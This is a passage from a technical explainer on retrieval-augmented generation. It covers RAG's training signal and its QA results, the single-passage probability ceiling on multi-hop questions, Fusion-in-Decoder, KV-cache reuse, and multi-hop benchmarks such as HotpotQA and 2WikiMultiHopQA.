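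Lewis and colleagues call this Thorough Decoding. With 50 passages that all lead to different answers, it needs 2,450 extra runs of the generator. Fast Decoding skips these runs by treating the missing probabilities as zero. In the example, the totals would then be 0.49 and 0.16, and the same answer would win. Fast Decoding can pick a different answer when a candidate has a moderate probability with many passages but is the top answer for only a few of them. Lewis and colleagues used Thorough Decoding for question answering, where answers are short, and Fast Decoding for longer texts, where Thorough Decoding did not improve results.

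### Learning to search from answers alone

Training adjusts the weights to make the correct answers in the training data more probable. The loss for each training pair (x, y) is −ln p(y | x), with p(y | x) from one of the two formulas above. The loss depends on the retriever's scores, so training changes these scores too, without needing a label for the right passage.

The direction of the change follows from a short calculation. Write s(z) for the retriever's score of passage z, and put the definition of p(z | x) into the formula for RAG-Sequence. The logarithm of a fraction is the difference of two logarithms, so

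ln p(y | x) = ln Σ_z [ e^s(z) × p(y | x, z) ] − ln Σ_z e^s(z)

Now take the slope of each part with respect to the score of one passage. The slope of the logarithm of such a sum is that passage's share of the sum. In the second part, the share is p(z | x), the probability of the passage before anyone knows the answer, which statisticians call the prior. In the first part, the share is p(z | x, y), the probability of the passage once the correct answer is known, or the posterior. Therefore

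slope of ln p(y | x) with respect to s(z) = p(z | x, y) − p(z | x)

In the example, the correct answer is "Ada Quill". Passage A contributes 0.486 of the total of 0.506, so its posterior is 0.96. Its prior was 0.6, so training pushes its score up with a strength of 0.36. Passage D has a posterior of 0.04 and had a prior of 0.4, so training pushes its score down with the same strength.

Guu and colleagues derived an equivalent expression for REALM, which uses the same kind of sum:

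p(z | x) × [ p(y | x, z) / p(y | x) − 1 ]

The bracket is positive only if the answer is more likely with this passage than on average, so a passage gains only if it makes the answer more likely by itself, regardless of what it would add to another passage. For RAG-Token, the same calculation applies to each token, given the correct tokens before it, and the slope is the sum over the tokens, so a passage can gain by making part of the answer more likely.

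The gradient of DPR's loss has the same form, with a label in place of the posterior: 1 for the passage marked as correct and 0 for the others. RAG instead uses the generator to set a label between 0 and 1 for each passage. This label can be wrong, because a passage that leads BART to the right words by chance has its score raised as much as one that contains the fact.

The gradients of the loss with respect to the retrieved passages' scores sum to zero, so training can raise one passage's score only relative to the others in the list. Passages outside the top k get no gradient. If the retriever misses the right passage, training still favours whichever retrieved passage made the answer most likely.

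The signal also disappears if the generator ignores the passages. The answer then has the same probability with each of them, every posterior equals its prior, and the slope is zero. Lewis and colleagues saw this in early experiments on tasks such as story writing. The retriever "collapsed" and returned the same passages for every input, and the generator learned to ignore them, so the system did no better than BART alone. They suggest this may happen because such tasks depend less on facts, or because long outputs give the retriever a weaker signal.

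A poor retriever can cause the same problem at the start of training. REALM avoided this with ORQA's warm-up task. For question answering, RAG avoids it by starting from DPR, which was trained on labelled passages. Joint training therefore benefits from those labels, even though it needs none of its own.

This signal reaches the retriever only because the retriever's scores weight the generator's outputs. *Re2G* (Glass, Rossiello and colleagues, 2022) added a reranker between the two and used the reranker's scores as the weights instead. The reranker then learned from the answers, but the gradient for the question encoder became zero. Adding DPR's scores to the reranker's restored the gradient but made DPR much worse at finding candidate passages, because DPR learned to complement the reranker by giving its highest scores to passages the reranker tended to underrate. Training DPR to imitate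 the reranker's probabilities worked on most tasks.

### Why the passage vectors stay fixed

A passage's score depends on both the question's vector and the passage's vector, so training could update both encoders. Lewis and colleagues train only the question encoder and the generator. Updating the passage encoder would mean recomputing the stored vectors, as REALM does during pre-training. Guu and colleagues kept those vectors fixed when they later trained REALM to answer questions.

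Lewis and colleagues write that they did not need to update the passage encoder for strong results, but they report no experiment comparing training with and without updates. Cao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving End-to-End Training of Retrieval-Augmented Generation Models via Joint Stochastic Approximation*, tested updating it on a set of conversational questions with only 68,000 passages, where recomputing the index took less than two minutes. They trained RAG with the 2020 method and rebuilt the index every 100 steps. The share of questions with the right passage in first place rose from 39.0% to 47.8%, and the share with it in the top ten rose from 83.4% to 89.8%.

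Rebuilding the Wikipedia index once took six hours. Rebuilding it every 100 steps of a 20,000-step training run would have added 1,200 hours, or 50 days. Rebuilding every 2,000 to 5,000 steps was feasible but improved results only marginally. RAG therefore keeps the index fixed to save computing time. This probably matters most for rare names, since in the birthplace experiment most of DPR's errors on them came from the passage vectors, which RAG leaves unchanged.

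### Results on question answering

Lewis and colleagues tested RAG on four sets of questions. Two of them, WebQuestions and CuratedTREC, have only 3,418 and 635 training questions, so for these they started training from the RAG model already trained on Natural Questions. In the tests, RAG-Token used 15 passages per question and RAG-Sequence used 50. The table gives the exact-match percentage on each test set.

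| System | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | WebQuestions | CuratedTREC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REALM | 40.4 | not reported | 40.7 | 46.8 |
| DPR with its reader | 41.5 | 57.9 | 41.1 | 50.6 |
| RAG-Token | 44.1 | 55.2 | 45.5 | 50.0 |
| RAG-Sequence | 44.5 | 56.8 | 45.2 | 52.2 |

RAG-Sequence scored three points higher than DPR on Natural Questions but about one point lower on TriviaQA. RAG has 626 million parameters, including its two encoders. The closed-book model closest to it in size, a T5 with 770 million parameters, answered 28.9% of Natural Questions correctly. RAG also needs its index, which used about 100 gigabytes of memory, or 36 after compression.

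On Natural Questions, RAG-Sequence kept improving as it used more passages, while RAG-Token performed best with ten. This may be because RAG-Token never lowers the weight of a passage that has already predicted the answer badly, so a longer list adds more noise.

A generator can also give an answer that no retrieved passage contains. On Natural Questions, RAG was right in 11.8% of the cases where no retrieved passage contained the answer, while a reader that copies its answer from a passage would score zero. Some of these answers may come from passages that contain clues to the answer, and others from what BART learned in its own training, but Lewis and colleagues do not measure how many come from each.

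Two weakened versions of the system were trained to measure how much the retriever contributes. One keeps DPR's question encoder frozen and trains only the generator, and the other replaces DPR with BM25. On the Natural Questions development set, the full RAG-Sequence model scored 44.0%, compared with 41.2% with the frozen retriever and 31.8% with BM25. The corresponding RAG-Token scores were 43.5%, 37.8% and 29.7%, respectively.

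Using DPR instead of BM25 raised RAG-Sequence's score by about nine points, and training the question encoder on the answers added almost three more. With the question encoder frozen, RAG-Sequence scored about the same as DPR with its own reader. Those two scores come from different sets of questions, but the full RAG-Sequence model did almost equally well on both sets. So most of its lead over DPR on Natural Questions seems to come from the better-trained question encoder, and little from writing the answer instead of copying it.

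Apart from its search results, the BM25 version was at a disadvantage because it computed the passage probabilities from BM25's raw scores, which were not designed for that purpose. A passage that leads the next one by 5 points becomes about 148 times as probable, so the system may have relied almost entirely on a single passage.

BM25 did better than RAG's own retriever on FEVER, a fact-checking task in which a system decides whether Wikipedia supports a claim, refutes it or does not settle it. RAG labelled 75.1% of the development claims correctly with BM25 and 74.5% with its own retriever. Lewis and colleagues think this is because the claims are mostly about named entities, which suit a search that matches words.

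FEVER also records which articles contain the evidence for each claim. Although RAG was not trained on these records, its top retrieved passage came from one of the recorded articles for 71% of claims, and its top ten included a passage from one of them for 90%.

### Replacing the index

Lewis and colleagues tested whether replacing the index updates the system's answers. They built one index from a December 2016 copy of Wikipedia and another from a December 2018 copy. Using the same trained model with each index, they asked questions such as "Who is the President of Peru?" about 82 world leadership positions whose holders had changed between the two dates.

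RAG named the 2016 leader for 70% of the positions with the 2016 index, and the 2018 leader for 68% with the 2018 index. When the index and the expected answers came from different years, accuracy fell to 12% for the 2016 leaders with the 2018 index and 4% for the 2018 leaders with the 2016 index. BART's weights were the same throughout, so the answers came mostly from the passages. The 12% may be higher than the 4% because a 2018 article often still mentions the previous leader, while a 2016 article can rarely name the next one.

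This test is favourable because each question asks for one fact and names the office directly, and Wikipedia usually states the answer in one sentence.

### Writing quiz clues

Lewis and colleagues also tested RAG on longer texts, including clues for the American quiz show *Jeopardy!*. Contestants get a statement and have to name the person, place or thing it describes. In the experiment, the system received the name and had to write the statement. Given "Washington", BART on its own falsely wrote that the state has more counties than any other. RAG-Token wrote that Washington is the only US state named after a president.

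Evaluators, who could look up facts on the internet, then compared 452 pairs of clues, one by BART and one by RAG-Token. The order within pairs varied so that it would not reveal which model wrote which clue. RAG's clue was more factual in 42.7% of the pairs and BART's in 7.1%. Both were good in 11.7% and both poor in 17.7%, and the evaluators did not reach a majority in 20.8%. RAG's clue was more specific in 37.4% of the pairs and BART's in 16.8%.

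RAG-Token scored higher than RAG-Sequence at generating *Jeopardy!* clues, unlike in question answering. Lewis and colleagues point out that these clues often contain two separate pieces of information, and give the input "Hemingway" as an example. The retriever returned five passages, one of which mentions the novel *A Farewell to Arms* and another *The Sun Also Rises*. RAG-Token wrote a clue describing *The Sun Also Rises* as a novel by the writer of *A Farewell to Arms*.

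To see where each word came from, Lewis and colleagues computed the posterior probability of each passage at every token, the same quantity that appears in the training signal. The passage mentioning *The Sun Also Rises* had a high posterior at the word "Sun", and the other passage had a high posterior at the start of *A Farewell to Arms*.

After the first token of each title, the posterior spread out over all five passages. The rest of the title was then about equally likely whichever passage BART used, which suggests that BART had already learned the title in training. Lewis and colleagues checked this by giving BART the beginning of the clue without any passages. BART completed the first title correctly from "The Sun", and completed the other when given the clue up to its "A".

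So the passages prompted the choice of titles, and BART's weights supplied most of the words. The example shows one sentence drawing on two passages, but the titles are independent facts, and neither passage was needed to find or understand the other.

### How the meaning of "RAG" widened

Lewis and colleagues presented RAG as a way to fine-tune a pretrained retriever and generator together. Cao and colleagues observe that the term now more often refers to any method that retrieves and then generates. The most common version leaves out both the sum over passages and the joint training.

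*Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent Systems* (Weber, 2026) describes what people now usually build. Dense retrieval finds the chunks of text closest to the question, the system inserts them into a language model's prompt, and the model writes the answer. Weber calls this "RAG in the narrow sense". It differs from the 2020 model because it puts all the chunks into a single input and no longer uses formulas to combine separate predictions. *Parametric Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025) also describes existing RAG methods as appending the retrieved documents to the model's input, and proposes building the documents into the model's weights instead.

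Joint training has mostly disappeared as well. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) even defines RAG as a technique that leaves the model's weights unchanged. Tang, Li and colleagues (2026), in their review *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era*, also describe the generator as frozen. They explain that fine-tuning requires access to the weights, which the owners of many commercial models do not provide, and can damage abilities the model already had.

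Developers who do train their systems usually train one part at a time. *Direct Retrieval-augmented Optimization* (Shi, Yan and colleagues, 2025) reports that most work either adapts the retriever to a frozen language model or teaches the language model to use what an existing retriever returns. A frozen retriever no longer learns from errors in the answers, so it cannot improve along with the generator. Cao and colleagues consider this a weakness.

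A smaller line of research has continued to train the retriever and generator jointly. Cao and colleagues retrained the 2020 RAG model with newer parts, using the embedding model BGE-large as the retriever and Mistral-7B, a language model with about 7 billion parameters, as the generator. It reached 50.5% exact match on Natural Questions. Joint training also improved retrieval, raising the share of questions with the best passage among the top ten, as judged by OpenAI's GPT-4o, from 63.7% to 67.0%. Adding a helper retriever that is given the correct answer during training raised exact match by only another half a point on Natural Questions and by 2.4 points on TriviaQA.

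Zamani and Bendersky (2024), in *Stochastic RAG*, treat the whole list of passages as the hidden variable. They object that training with one passage at a time is unrealistic, because RAG systems in practice give the generator several at once. During training, they draw lists at random according to the retriever's scores. Their method improved a strong existing system with a 3-billion-parameter generator on all seven datasets they tried, by 0.3 to 3 points. Shi and colleagues make the same objection and also train on lists, with a language model that selects and orders the passages.

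The original formula is still used when documents must be kept apart. In *CONCORD* (2026), some documents stay on a user's device and others in the cloud. The system computes next-token probabilities from each document separately, then adds them up with a weight for each document, as RAG-Token does. Only the probabilities have to leave the place where the document is stored.

The name RAG has also spread to systems in which the language model takes part in the search. In Weber's narrow sense, the model only writes an answer from the text it receives. In what Weber and Tang and colleagues call agentic RAG, the model decides what to search for and can search again after reading the results.

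## Reading passages one at a time and reading them together

The 2020 RAG model gives its generator one passage at a time, which makes it weak at questions that need facts from two passages. In the library example, it can retrieve both relevant passages and still answer with the wrong town.

### The ceiling set by the best single passage

RAG-Sequence takes a weighted average of the probabilities that an answer gets with each passage. The weights add up to 1, and such an average can never exceed the largest number that goes into it. So for any answer y,

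p(y | x) ≤ the highest p(y | x, z) among the retrieved passages z

Lewis and colleagues do not mention this ceiling, but it follows from their formula. The ceiling does not matter when one passage answers the question, because the generator can give the answer a probability close to 1 from that passage alone. For a multi-hop question, no single passage is enough for that unless the generator learned the missing fact in training.

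The library question asks for the town where the architect of the Larne Street Library was born. Suppose the retriever and the generator produce these invented probabilities:

| | Passage A: Ada Quill designed the library | Passage B: Ada Quill was born in Torvik | Passage C: another library's architect was born in Melby | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retriever's weight | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 | |
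| "Torvik" | 0.02 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.027 |
| "Melby" | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.4 | 0.133 |

With passage A the generator can only guess, and passage B doesn't show that Ada Quill is the architect, so "Torvik" gets a probability of at most 0.15. Passage C resembles the question most closely, and "Melby" gets 0.4.

The total for "Torvik" is 0.6 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.15 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.027. For "Melby" it is 0.012 + 0.001 + 0.12 = 0.133, so RAG-Sequence outputs "Melby".

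The model can still answer correctly despite the ceiling. Without passage C, the remaining weights would grow in proportion and "Torvik" would lead by 0.039 to 0.019. If the retriever put all its weight on passage B, "Torvik" would lead by 0.15 to 0.01, but the retriever would have to do so without any sign that Ada Quill is the architect. A model that read A and B together could make "Torvik" almost certain. No choice of weights can reproduce that, because the formula has no term for two passages read together. The probability of "Torvik" never exceeds 0.15, so a distractor can easily beat it.

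### What training does to the first passage in the chain

Training pushes a passage's score up or down in proportion to its posterior minus its prior. Passage A contributes 0.012 of the total probability of 0.027 for the correct answer, "Torvik", which gives it a posterior of 0.44. Because its prior is 0.6, training pushes its score down with a strength of 0.16. Passage B has a posterior of 0.56 and a prior of 0.1, so its score goes up. Passage C's score goes down, as it should, but passage A's score also goes down, even though no reader could establish the answer without passage A.

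Training lowers passage A's score because passage A gives "Torvik" a probability of 0.02, below the average of 0.027. If the retriever had missed passage B, passage A would supply the whole probability of "Torvik" and its score would rise. Training therefore penalises the first passage of the chain only when the second, which completes it, has also been retrieved.

Training also makes the generator more likely to write "Torvik" after reading each passage, in proportion to that passage's posterior. In this example, 44% of the weight goes to passage A, which doesn't mention the town, so the generator can learn to write "Torvik" after reading it only by memorising the answer.

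Lewis and colleagues did not test RAG on a set of multi-hop questions, so their results do not show how large these effects are.

### Carrying a fact in the text already written

RAG-Token can get around the ceiling. When its generator predicts a token with one passage, the input also includes the tokens already written, whichever passages they came from. Suppose the system starts its answer with "Ada Quill, who was born in". The name from passage A is now in the input alongside passage B, so "Torvik" might get a probability of 0.95 with passage B instead of 0.15.

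The total for "Torvik" rises to 0.6 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.107, about four times what it was. "Torvik" may still lose, because RAG-Token does not update the retriever's weights, so passage B still counts for only a tenth. If the probability of "Melby" with passage C stays at 0.4, its total is higher, at 0.133. If the name already written lowers that probability to 0.2, for example, the total for "Melby" falls to 0.073 and "Torvik" wins.

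Training also does little to make RAG write the name first, because the answers in question-answering training data are mostly a few words long. Exact match would count the longer answer as wrong. If the answer is the single token "Torvik", the ceiling applies to RAG-Token as well.

Lewis and colleagues write that RAG-Token can "choose content from several documents". In their Hemingway clue, the answer only has to list two book titles, and each word needs at most one passage. The birthplace of the library's architect is a derived fact, one that follows only from two passages together. Questions that compare two things also need derived facts. If one passage gives the year the library opened and another gives the year the town hall opened, neither passage alone shows which building is older. RAG-Token can derive a fact only if it writes out the link between the passages before the answer.

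### RAG on questions that need two articles

*KILT* (2020), a benchmark of eleven datasets that all use the same copy of Wikipedia, includes HotpotQA, a set of questions meant to need two Wikipedia articles each. RAG answered 27.0% of these exactly right, compared with 44.4% on Natural Questions. BART without retrieval scored 15.4% on HotpotQA and 21.8% on Natural Questions, so the retrieved passages added about 12 and 23 points.

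The ceiling is only one possible cause of this difference, because the search was also worse on HotpotQA. On Natural Questions, the top-ranked article was the right one 59.5% of the time. On HotpotQA, where each question needs two articles, the top two results contained on average 30.6% of the needed articles.

*KILT* also has a stricter score, which counts a correct answer only if the needed articles are at the top of the retrieved list. Zamani and Bendersky quote RAG's results from the benchmark's public leaderboard: 32.7% on Natural Questions and 3.2% on HotpotQA. So for almost nine in ten of RAG's correct answers on HotpotQA, at least one of the two needed articles was missing from the top two. The missing article may have been further down the list, but some of these answers probably came from a single passage or from BART's training.

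Xiong, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Answering Complex Open-Domain Questions with Multi-Hop Dense Retrieval*, changed the formula itself. Their "multi-hop RAG" retrieves a first passage z₁, searches again with the question and z₁ together to find a second passage z₂, and lets the generator read the pair:

p(y | x) = Σ_z₁ Σ_z₂ [ p(z₁ | x) × p(z₂ | x, z₁) × Π_i p(yᵢ | x, z₁, z₂, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁) ]

The best pair of passages now sets the upper limit on an answer's probability. In the library example, suppose passage A has a weight of 0.6, passage B has a weight of 0.8 once the system has found A, and the model gives "Torvik" a probability of 0.9 after reading both. This pair alone then adds 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.9, or about 0.43, to the probability of "Torvik". However, the number of combinations multiplies with each hop. Xiong and colleagues used four first passages and four second passages for each of them,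 which makes 16 pairs. A third hop with four passages for each pair would make 64 triples.

Multi-hop RAG answered 51.2% of the HotpotQA development questions exactly right. ELECTRA, a reader that copies its answer from the text, scored 53.8% with the single best pair of passages and 61.7% with the best 50 pairs. Xiong and colleagues think that a small generator and memory limits on the number of passages hurt multi-hop RAG. Reading pairs removes the limit to one passage, but taking a weighted sum over the pairs did not work particularly well.

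### Fusion-in-Decoder

Izacard and Grave (2020), in *Leveraging Passage Retrieval with Generative Models for Open Domain Question Answering*, dropped the sum. Their model, Fusion-in-Decoder (FiD), uses T5, which has an encoder and a decoder like BART. Both are transformers, networks that rely on an operation called attention. For each token, attention weighs the other tokens it has access to and mixes in information from the most relevant ones. FiD answers a question in four steps:

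1. DPR retrieves 100 passages.
2. The system joins the question to each passage and its title, which gives 100 separate texts.
3. The encoder processes each text on its own and produces a vector for every token.
4. The system puts the vectors from all 100 texts into one long sequence, and the decoder attends to the whole sequence for every token it writes.

RAG combines probabilities after the decoder has processed each passage separately, whereas FiD combines the passages' vectors before the decoder starts. Because FiD does not average over passages, its output probabilities are not capped at the highest probability that any single passage gives.

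FiD answered 48.2% of Natural Questions exactly right with its base model (220 million parameters) and 51.4% with its large one (770 million), compared with 44.5% for RAG-Sequence. On TriviaQA, the two FiD models scored 65.0% and 67.6%, compared with 56.8% for RAG-Sequence. Size does not explain the gain, since the base model is about half as large as RAG's generator. Better retrieval does not explain it either, because Izacard and Grave used DPR unchanged, while RAG's question encoder had been trained further. The experiment does not rule out that FiD's starting model, T5, is simply better than RAG's, BART.

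Going from 10 to 100 passages improved FiD's accuracy by 3.5% on Natural Questions and 6% on TriviaQA, whereas most readers that copy their answers from a passage stop improving at 10 to 20. Izacard and Grave take this as evidence that models like FiD combine information well. But most of these questions need only one passage. A longer list is more likely to include that passage and may contain the same answer several times, so the gain is weak evidence that FiD can derive facts by combining passages.

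FiD doesn't use the retriever's weights, so it has to learn which passages to rely on. Akimoto, Takeoka and Oyamada (2024), in *Context Quality Matters in Training Fusion-in-Decoder for Extractive Open-Domain Question Answering*, found that it adapts closely to the mix of relevant and irrelevant passages it sees in training. They gave it ten passages for each question from Natural Questions. When only one of the ten test passages was relevant, a model trained with one relevant passage scored 69.8%, and a model trained with three scored 53.9%. When three test passages were relevant, the first model scored 88.6% and the second 93.0%. The models trained with fewer relevant passages concentrated their attention more strongly on a few passages.

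The decoder's attention can also train the retriever. *A Memory Efficient Baseline for Open Domain Question Answering* (2020) describes a system whose retriever learns to score passages by how much the decoder attended to them. With it, FiD reached 50.4% and 54.7% on Natural Questions. In principle this could credit passage A more accurately than RAG's training does, because the decoder may attend to A while using it together with B. Most questions in that experiment needed only one passage, so it does not test this.

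### What the encoder cannot do

FiD encodes passages separately to save computation. The encoder's attention compares every token with every other token in its input, so the work grows with the square of the input's length. With 100 texts of 250 tokens, separate encoding needs 100 × 250², or 6.25 million, comparisons in each layer. Encoding all 25,000 tokens together would need 625 million, a hundred times as many. Even so, training on 100 passages took 425 GPU hours. Training on fewer passages first, then briefly on 100, took 147 hours and lowered accuracy by half a point.

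For the library question, this saving means that the encoder processes passage B, "Ada Quill was born in Torvik", with the question but without passage A. The vectors for "Torvik" cannot reflect that Ada Quill is the architect, and the vectors for passage A cannot contain her birthplace, so the decoder has to connect the two facts. One of its layers could get the name from passage A, and a later layer could use the name to find the town in passage B, before the decoder writes its first word.

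Ivgi, Shaham and Berant (2022), in *Efficient Long-Text Understanding with Short-Text Models*, tested whether a decoder can combine facts from passages that were encoded separately. They gave a small BART model only the two paragraphs needed for each HotpotQA question, each in its own encoder pass. It scored 76.5 on F1, which gives partial credit for answers that share some words with the reference, against 78.6 for the same network reading both paragraphs together. It also did much better than a model that read only the paragraph containing the answer, so the decoder was using both.

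Distractors make the task harder. Yavuz, Hashimoto and colleagues (2022), in *Modeling Multi-hop Question Answering as Single Sequence Prediction*, gave FiD ten paragraphs for each HotpotQA question, eight of them distractors. They then trained a version that, before answering, writes the title of the first article and the sentences it relies on, then does the same for the second article. Another version also encodes passages in pairs, joining the passage that seems to start the chain of reasoning to each of the others. They repeated the test on IIRC, where each question starts from one paragraph and needs information from linked articles. The table gives the exact-match percentages.

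| Model | HotpotQA | IIRC |
|---|---|---|
| FiD | 64.4 | 63.4 |
| FiD, writing out the path | 65.8 | 65.2 |
| FiD, writing out the path and encoding passages in pairs | 72.7 | 68.1 |

Writing the path first works the same way as RAG-Token writing "Ada Quill" before "Torvik", and it added less than two points on either dataset. Encoding in pairs added another seven points on HotpotQA and three on IIRC. Some of that gain may instead come from the starting passage, which an earlier run of the model chose and which is more prominent because every pair repeats it.

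Xiong and colleagues also tried FiD in their own system, which searches Wikipedia for the passages. With 50 pairs of passages, each pair encoded together, it scored 61.7%, the same as ELECTRA. On Natural Questions, however, FiD beat a similar copying reader by four points. Xiong and colleagues suggest that large generators do well on simple questions because they have memorised many of the facts, which helps less when the answer depends on a chain. FiD was slightly ahead on questions with a bridge entity, such as the library question, at 58.3% against 57.4%, but behind on questions that compare two things, at 75.3% against 79.0%.

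### All passages in one prompt

Systems that used large language models at first still read one passage at a time, because a model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once, was too small to hold many documents. *REPLUG* (2023) runs a language model once for each document and averages the probabilities of the next token, much as RAG-Token does. As windows grew, developers began to put all the documents into one prompt, which *Beyond Independent Passages* (2025) describes as the more recent approach.

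When the passages share one prompt, the model computes the probability of an answer given passages A, B and C together. It no longer averages over passages, so the best single passage no longer limits the answer's probability. Most current language models have no separate encoder and process the prompt from left to right, so each token can attend to everything before it but not to anything after it. If passage A comes before passage B, the vectors for "Torvik" can already reflect that Ada Quill designed the library. If B comes first, the model processes it without A and has to connect the two later, in passage A, in the question if that comes last, or while writing its answer.

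Reading all the passages together again for each new question is slow, so some systems process each passage once, store the intermediate values that attention uses (the KV cache), and join the stored values when a search returns those passages. *CacheRepair* (2026) says this shortens the wait for the first word of the answer. As in FiD's encoder, each passage is processed without access to the others, although the question and the answer can still attend to all of them. These systems are therefore a useful test of how much joint reading matters in current models.

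The loss is largest on multi-hop questions. *KVShareArena* (2026) compares methods for reusing stored passages on five models. Its scale runs from 0, a model's lowest reference score, to 1, its highest. Correcting only the positions of the stored passages gave 0.63 on questions about scientific papers, 0.55 on questions about a single document and 0.21 on multi-hop questions. The better repair methods raised the multi-hop score to about 0.5.

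Missing attention between passages explains only part of this. *CacheClip* (2025) points out that language models give unusually high attention to the first tokens of a text, whatever those tokens mean. Joined caches have these high-attention tokens at the start of every passage, a pattern that was absent from the models' training.

*KV Packet* (2026) separates the loss caused by the boundaries between stored passages from the loss caused by passages not attending to each other, using 2,000 HotpotQA questions and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. Joining stored passages without repair gave an F1 of 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1. Adding small trained components around each passage raised it to 0.42, and also letting the passages attend to each other raised it to 0.44. Ordinary joint reading reached 0.46. So the boundaries caused most of the loss, and attention between passages added about 0.02, close to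 the two-point difference in Ivgi and colleagues' test.

Both results may understate the value of joint reading. *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning* (2019) tested a reader on HotpotQA that scores each paragraph independently and answers from the best one, and found that this is enough for many of the dataset's questions. Still, the small differences suggest that it matters most that the part of the model that writes the answer can access all the passages. Letting the passages attend to each other beforehand helps less, except perhaps when there are many distractors, as in the test by Yavuz and colleagues.

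Putting the passages in a single prompt also discards the retriever's weights, so at most the position of passage C shows how the retriever ranked it against A and B. The model has to find the architect's name in A, match it to B and reject C, but nothing in the calculation makes it use both A and B. It can attempt this in its internal layers and answer at once, or it can first write that the architect is Ada Quill and then look for her birthplace with all three passages still available. Even then it may answer "Melby", and if the search missed passage B, the prompt does not contain her birthplace.

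## Multi-document questions and the tests that measure them

Testing whether a system can combine facts from two passages requires questions that no single passage answers. Researchers have produced several hundred thousand such questions since 2018. However, a system can answer many of them correctly by a shortcut, without combining passages, and newer models may have memorized the answers during training.

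### Four kinds of question

*A Survey on Multi-hop Question Answering and Generation* (Mavi, Jangra and Jatowt, 2022) defines a multi-hop question as one whose answer follows from two or more contexts, where a context can be a passage, a table or any other separate piece of information. Taken literally, this definition is too loose, because if one passage is enough to answer a question, so is that passage plus any other. It needs the extra condition that no single passage is enough, which depends on the collection as well as the question. Mavi and colleagues give the example of asking who was president of the United States in the year the Second World War began. Answering this takes one passage for the year and another for the president, unless a single passage mentions Roosevelt and the start of the war together.

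The library question is a chain, and its bridge entity is Ada Quill. A bridge entity is the person, place or thing that links two hops but is not named in the question. *HotpotQA* (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a question asking when the singer and songwriter of Radiohead was born, where the bridge entity is Thom Yorke.

A comparison question names both of its subjects, as in "Who has played for more NBA teams, Michael Jordan or Kobe Bryant?" Each player's article supplies one of the two facts the system needs.

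An intersection question asks for the one thing that meets several conditions. To find the former Pittsburgh Pirates player nicknamed "The Cobra", a system can take a list of former players from one article and the nickname from another.

Answering some questions requires every relevant passage in the collection. Suppose the Larne Street Library publishes a report each year, and someone asks how often it lent fewer books than the year before. Missing a single report can make the count wrong. *PluriHopRAG* (2025) calls these "pluri-hop" questions and argues that top-k search does not suit them. The system has to choose k without knowing how many passages are relevant, and recurring reports are so similar that the search also returns many irrelevant ones.

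Only a chain has to be followed in order, because a system cannot look up the architect's birthplace before it knows who the architect is. It can look up the two sides of a comparison, or the reports, in any order or at the same time. Order does not change the answer to an intersection either, but starting with the rarer condition saves work, since far fewer people have been called "The Cobra" than have played for the Pirates. Many questions combine these types. "Which movie has the director born first, La La Land or Tenet?" contains two chains followed by a comparison.

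### HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA

Yang and colleagues paid crowd workers to write the 112,779 questions in HotpotQA. In pilot studies, workers given arbitrary paragraphs struggled to write a sensible question that needed all of them, so the researchers used Wikipedia's links to pair paragraphs. If the opening paragraph of one article links to another article, the subject of the second can usually serve as a bridge entity. The researchers showed workers both opening paragraphs and asked for a question that required both. For comparison questions, the researchers drew pairs from 42 lists of similar things, such as the highest mountains on Earth.

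A small change in wording can determine whether a comparison question requires both paragraphs. The article on Iron Maiden is enough to answer whether Iron Maiden or AC/DC is from the UK, but answering whether the two bands are from the same country requires information about both.

The workers also marked the sentences they had relied on. The paragraphs containing these sentences are called the question's supporting passages, or gold passages, and researchers use them to check whether a system found the right text as well as the right answer. HotpotQA has two settings. In the distractor setting, the system receives the two gold paragraphs and eight others that share words with the question. In the full-wiki setting, it has to search the opening paragraphs of more than five million articles.

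*Constructing A Multi-hop QA Dataset for Comprehensive Evaluation of Reasoning Steps* (Ho, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) introduced 2WikiMultiHopQA, which has 192,606 questions generated by filling templates with facts from Wikidata. For example, Wikidata lists Summit Entertainment as the distributor of *La La Land* and Bernd Eichinger as a founder of Summit Entertainment, which together yield a question about who founded the company that distributed the film. The program keeps the question only if the film's Wikipedia summary mentions the company but not the founder, and the company's summary mentions the founder. Each question comes with the facts used to build it, so researchers can test whether a system recovers all of them.

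Some of the questions use one of 28 logical rules, such as the rule that a father's father is a paternal grandfather. *ConRAG* (2026) points out that a question about someone's paternal grandfather does not hint at the bridge entity, the father.

The program checks only that a name occurs in the text, so it sometimes picks a sentence that doesn't support the fact. For example, Wikidata lists Hrant Dink as Rakel Dink's spouse, but the sentence the program picked as evidence says only that she heads the Hrant Dink Foundation. Ho and colleagues checked 100 questions by hand and found this kind of mismatch in eight.

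### Answering from one paragraph

In *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*, Min and colleagues tested a model that answers each question from a single paragraph. It estimates how likely each paragraph is to contain no answer, then uses the one with the lowest estimate. In HotpotQA's distractor setting, it reached an F1 of 67.1 out of 100, compared with 69.8 for the best published system at the time.

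One question asks for the former name of the animal that a nature reserve in the Congo protects. The reader is meant to learn that the reserve protects the bonobo, then find the bonobo's old name, "pygmy chimpanzee". But only one of the ten paragraphs is about an animal, so a reader can find the answer without looking up the reserve. When Min and colleagues cut every question to its first five words, counting from the question word, the model still scored 52.1.

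People can use the same shortcuts. On 200 chain questions, graduate students scored 87.4 with all ten paragraphs. Another group, who did not see the gold paragraph that leads to the bridge entity, scored 82.1. Min and colleagues then sorted 100 chain questions by hand:

- 27 needed both paragraphs.
- 35 had distractors so weak that the type of answer gave it away, as with the bonobo.
- 26 contained more clues than necessary, so that part of the question was enough to find the answer.
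- 8 asked for a single fact.
- 4 had wrong or ambiguous reference answers.

Yang and colleagues had estimated that only about 6% of their questions needed just one paragraph. They considered what the full question asks for, whereas Min and colleagues considered how little a reader needs to pick out the answer from the paragraphs provided. Comparison questions were a better test of combining paragraphs. On those that needed both paragraphs, the one-paragraph model did about as well as chance.

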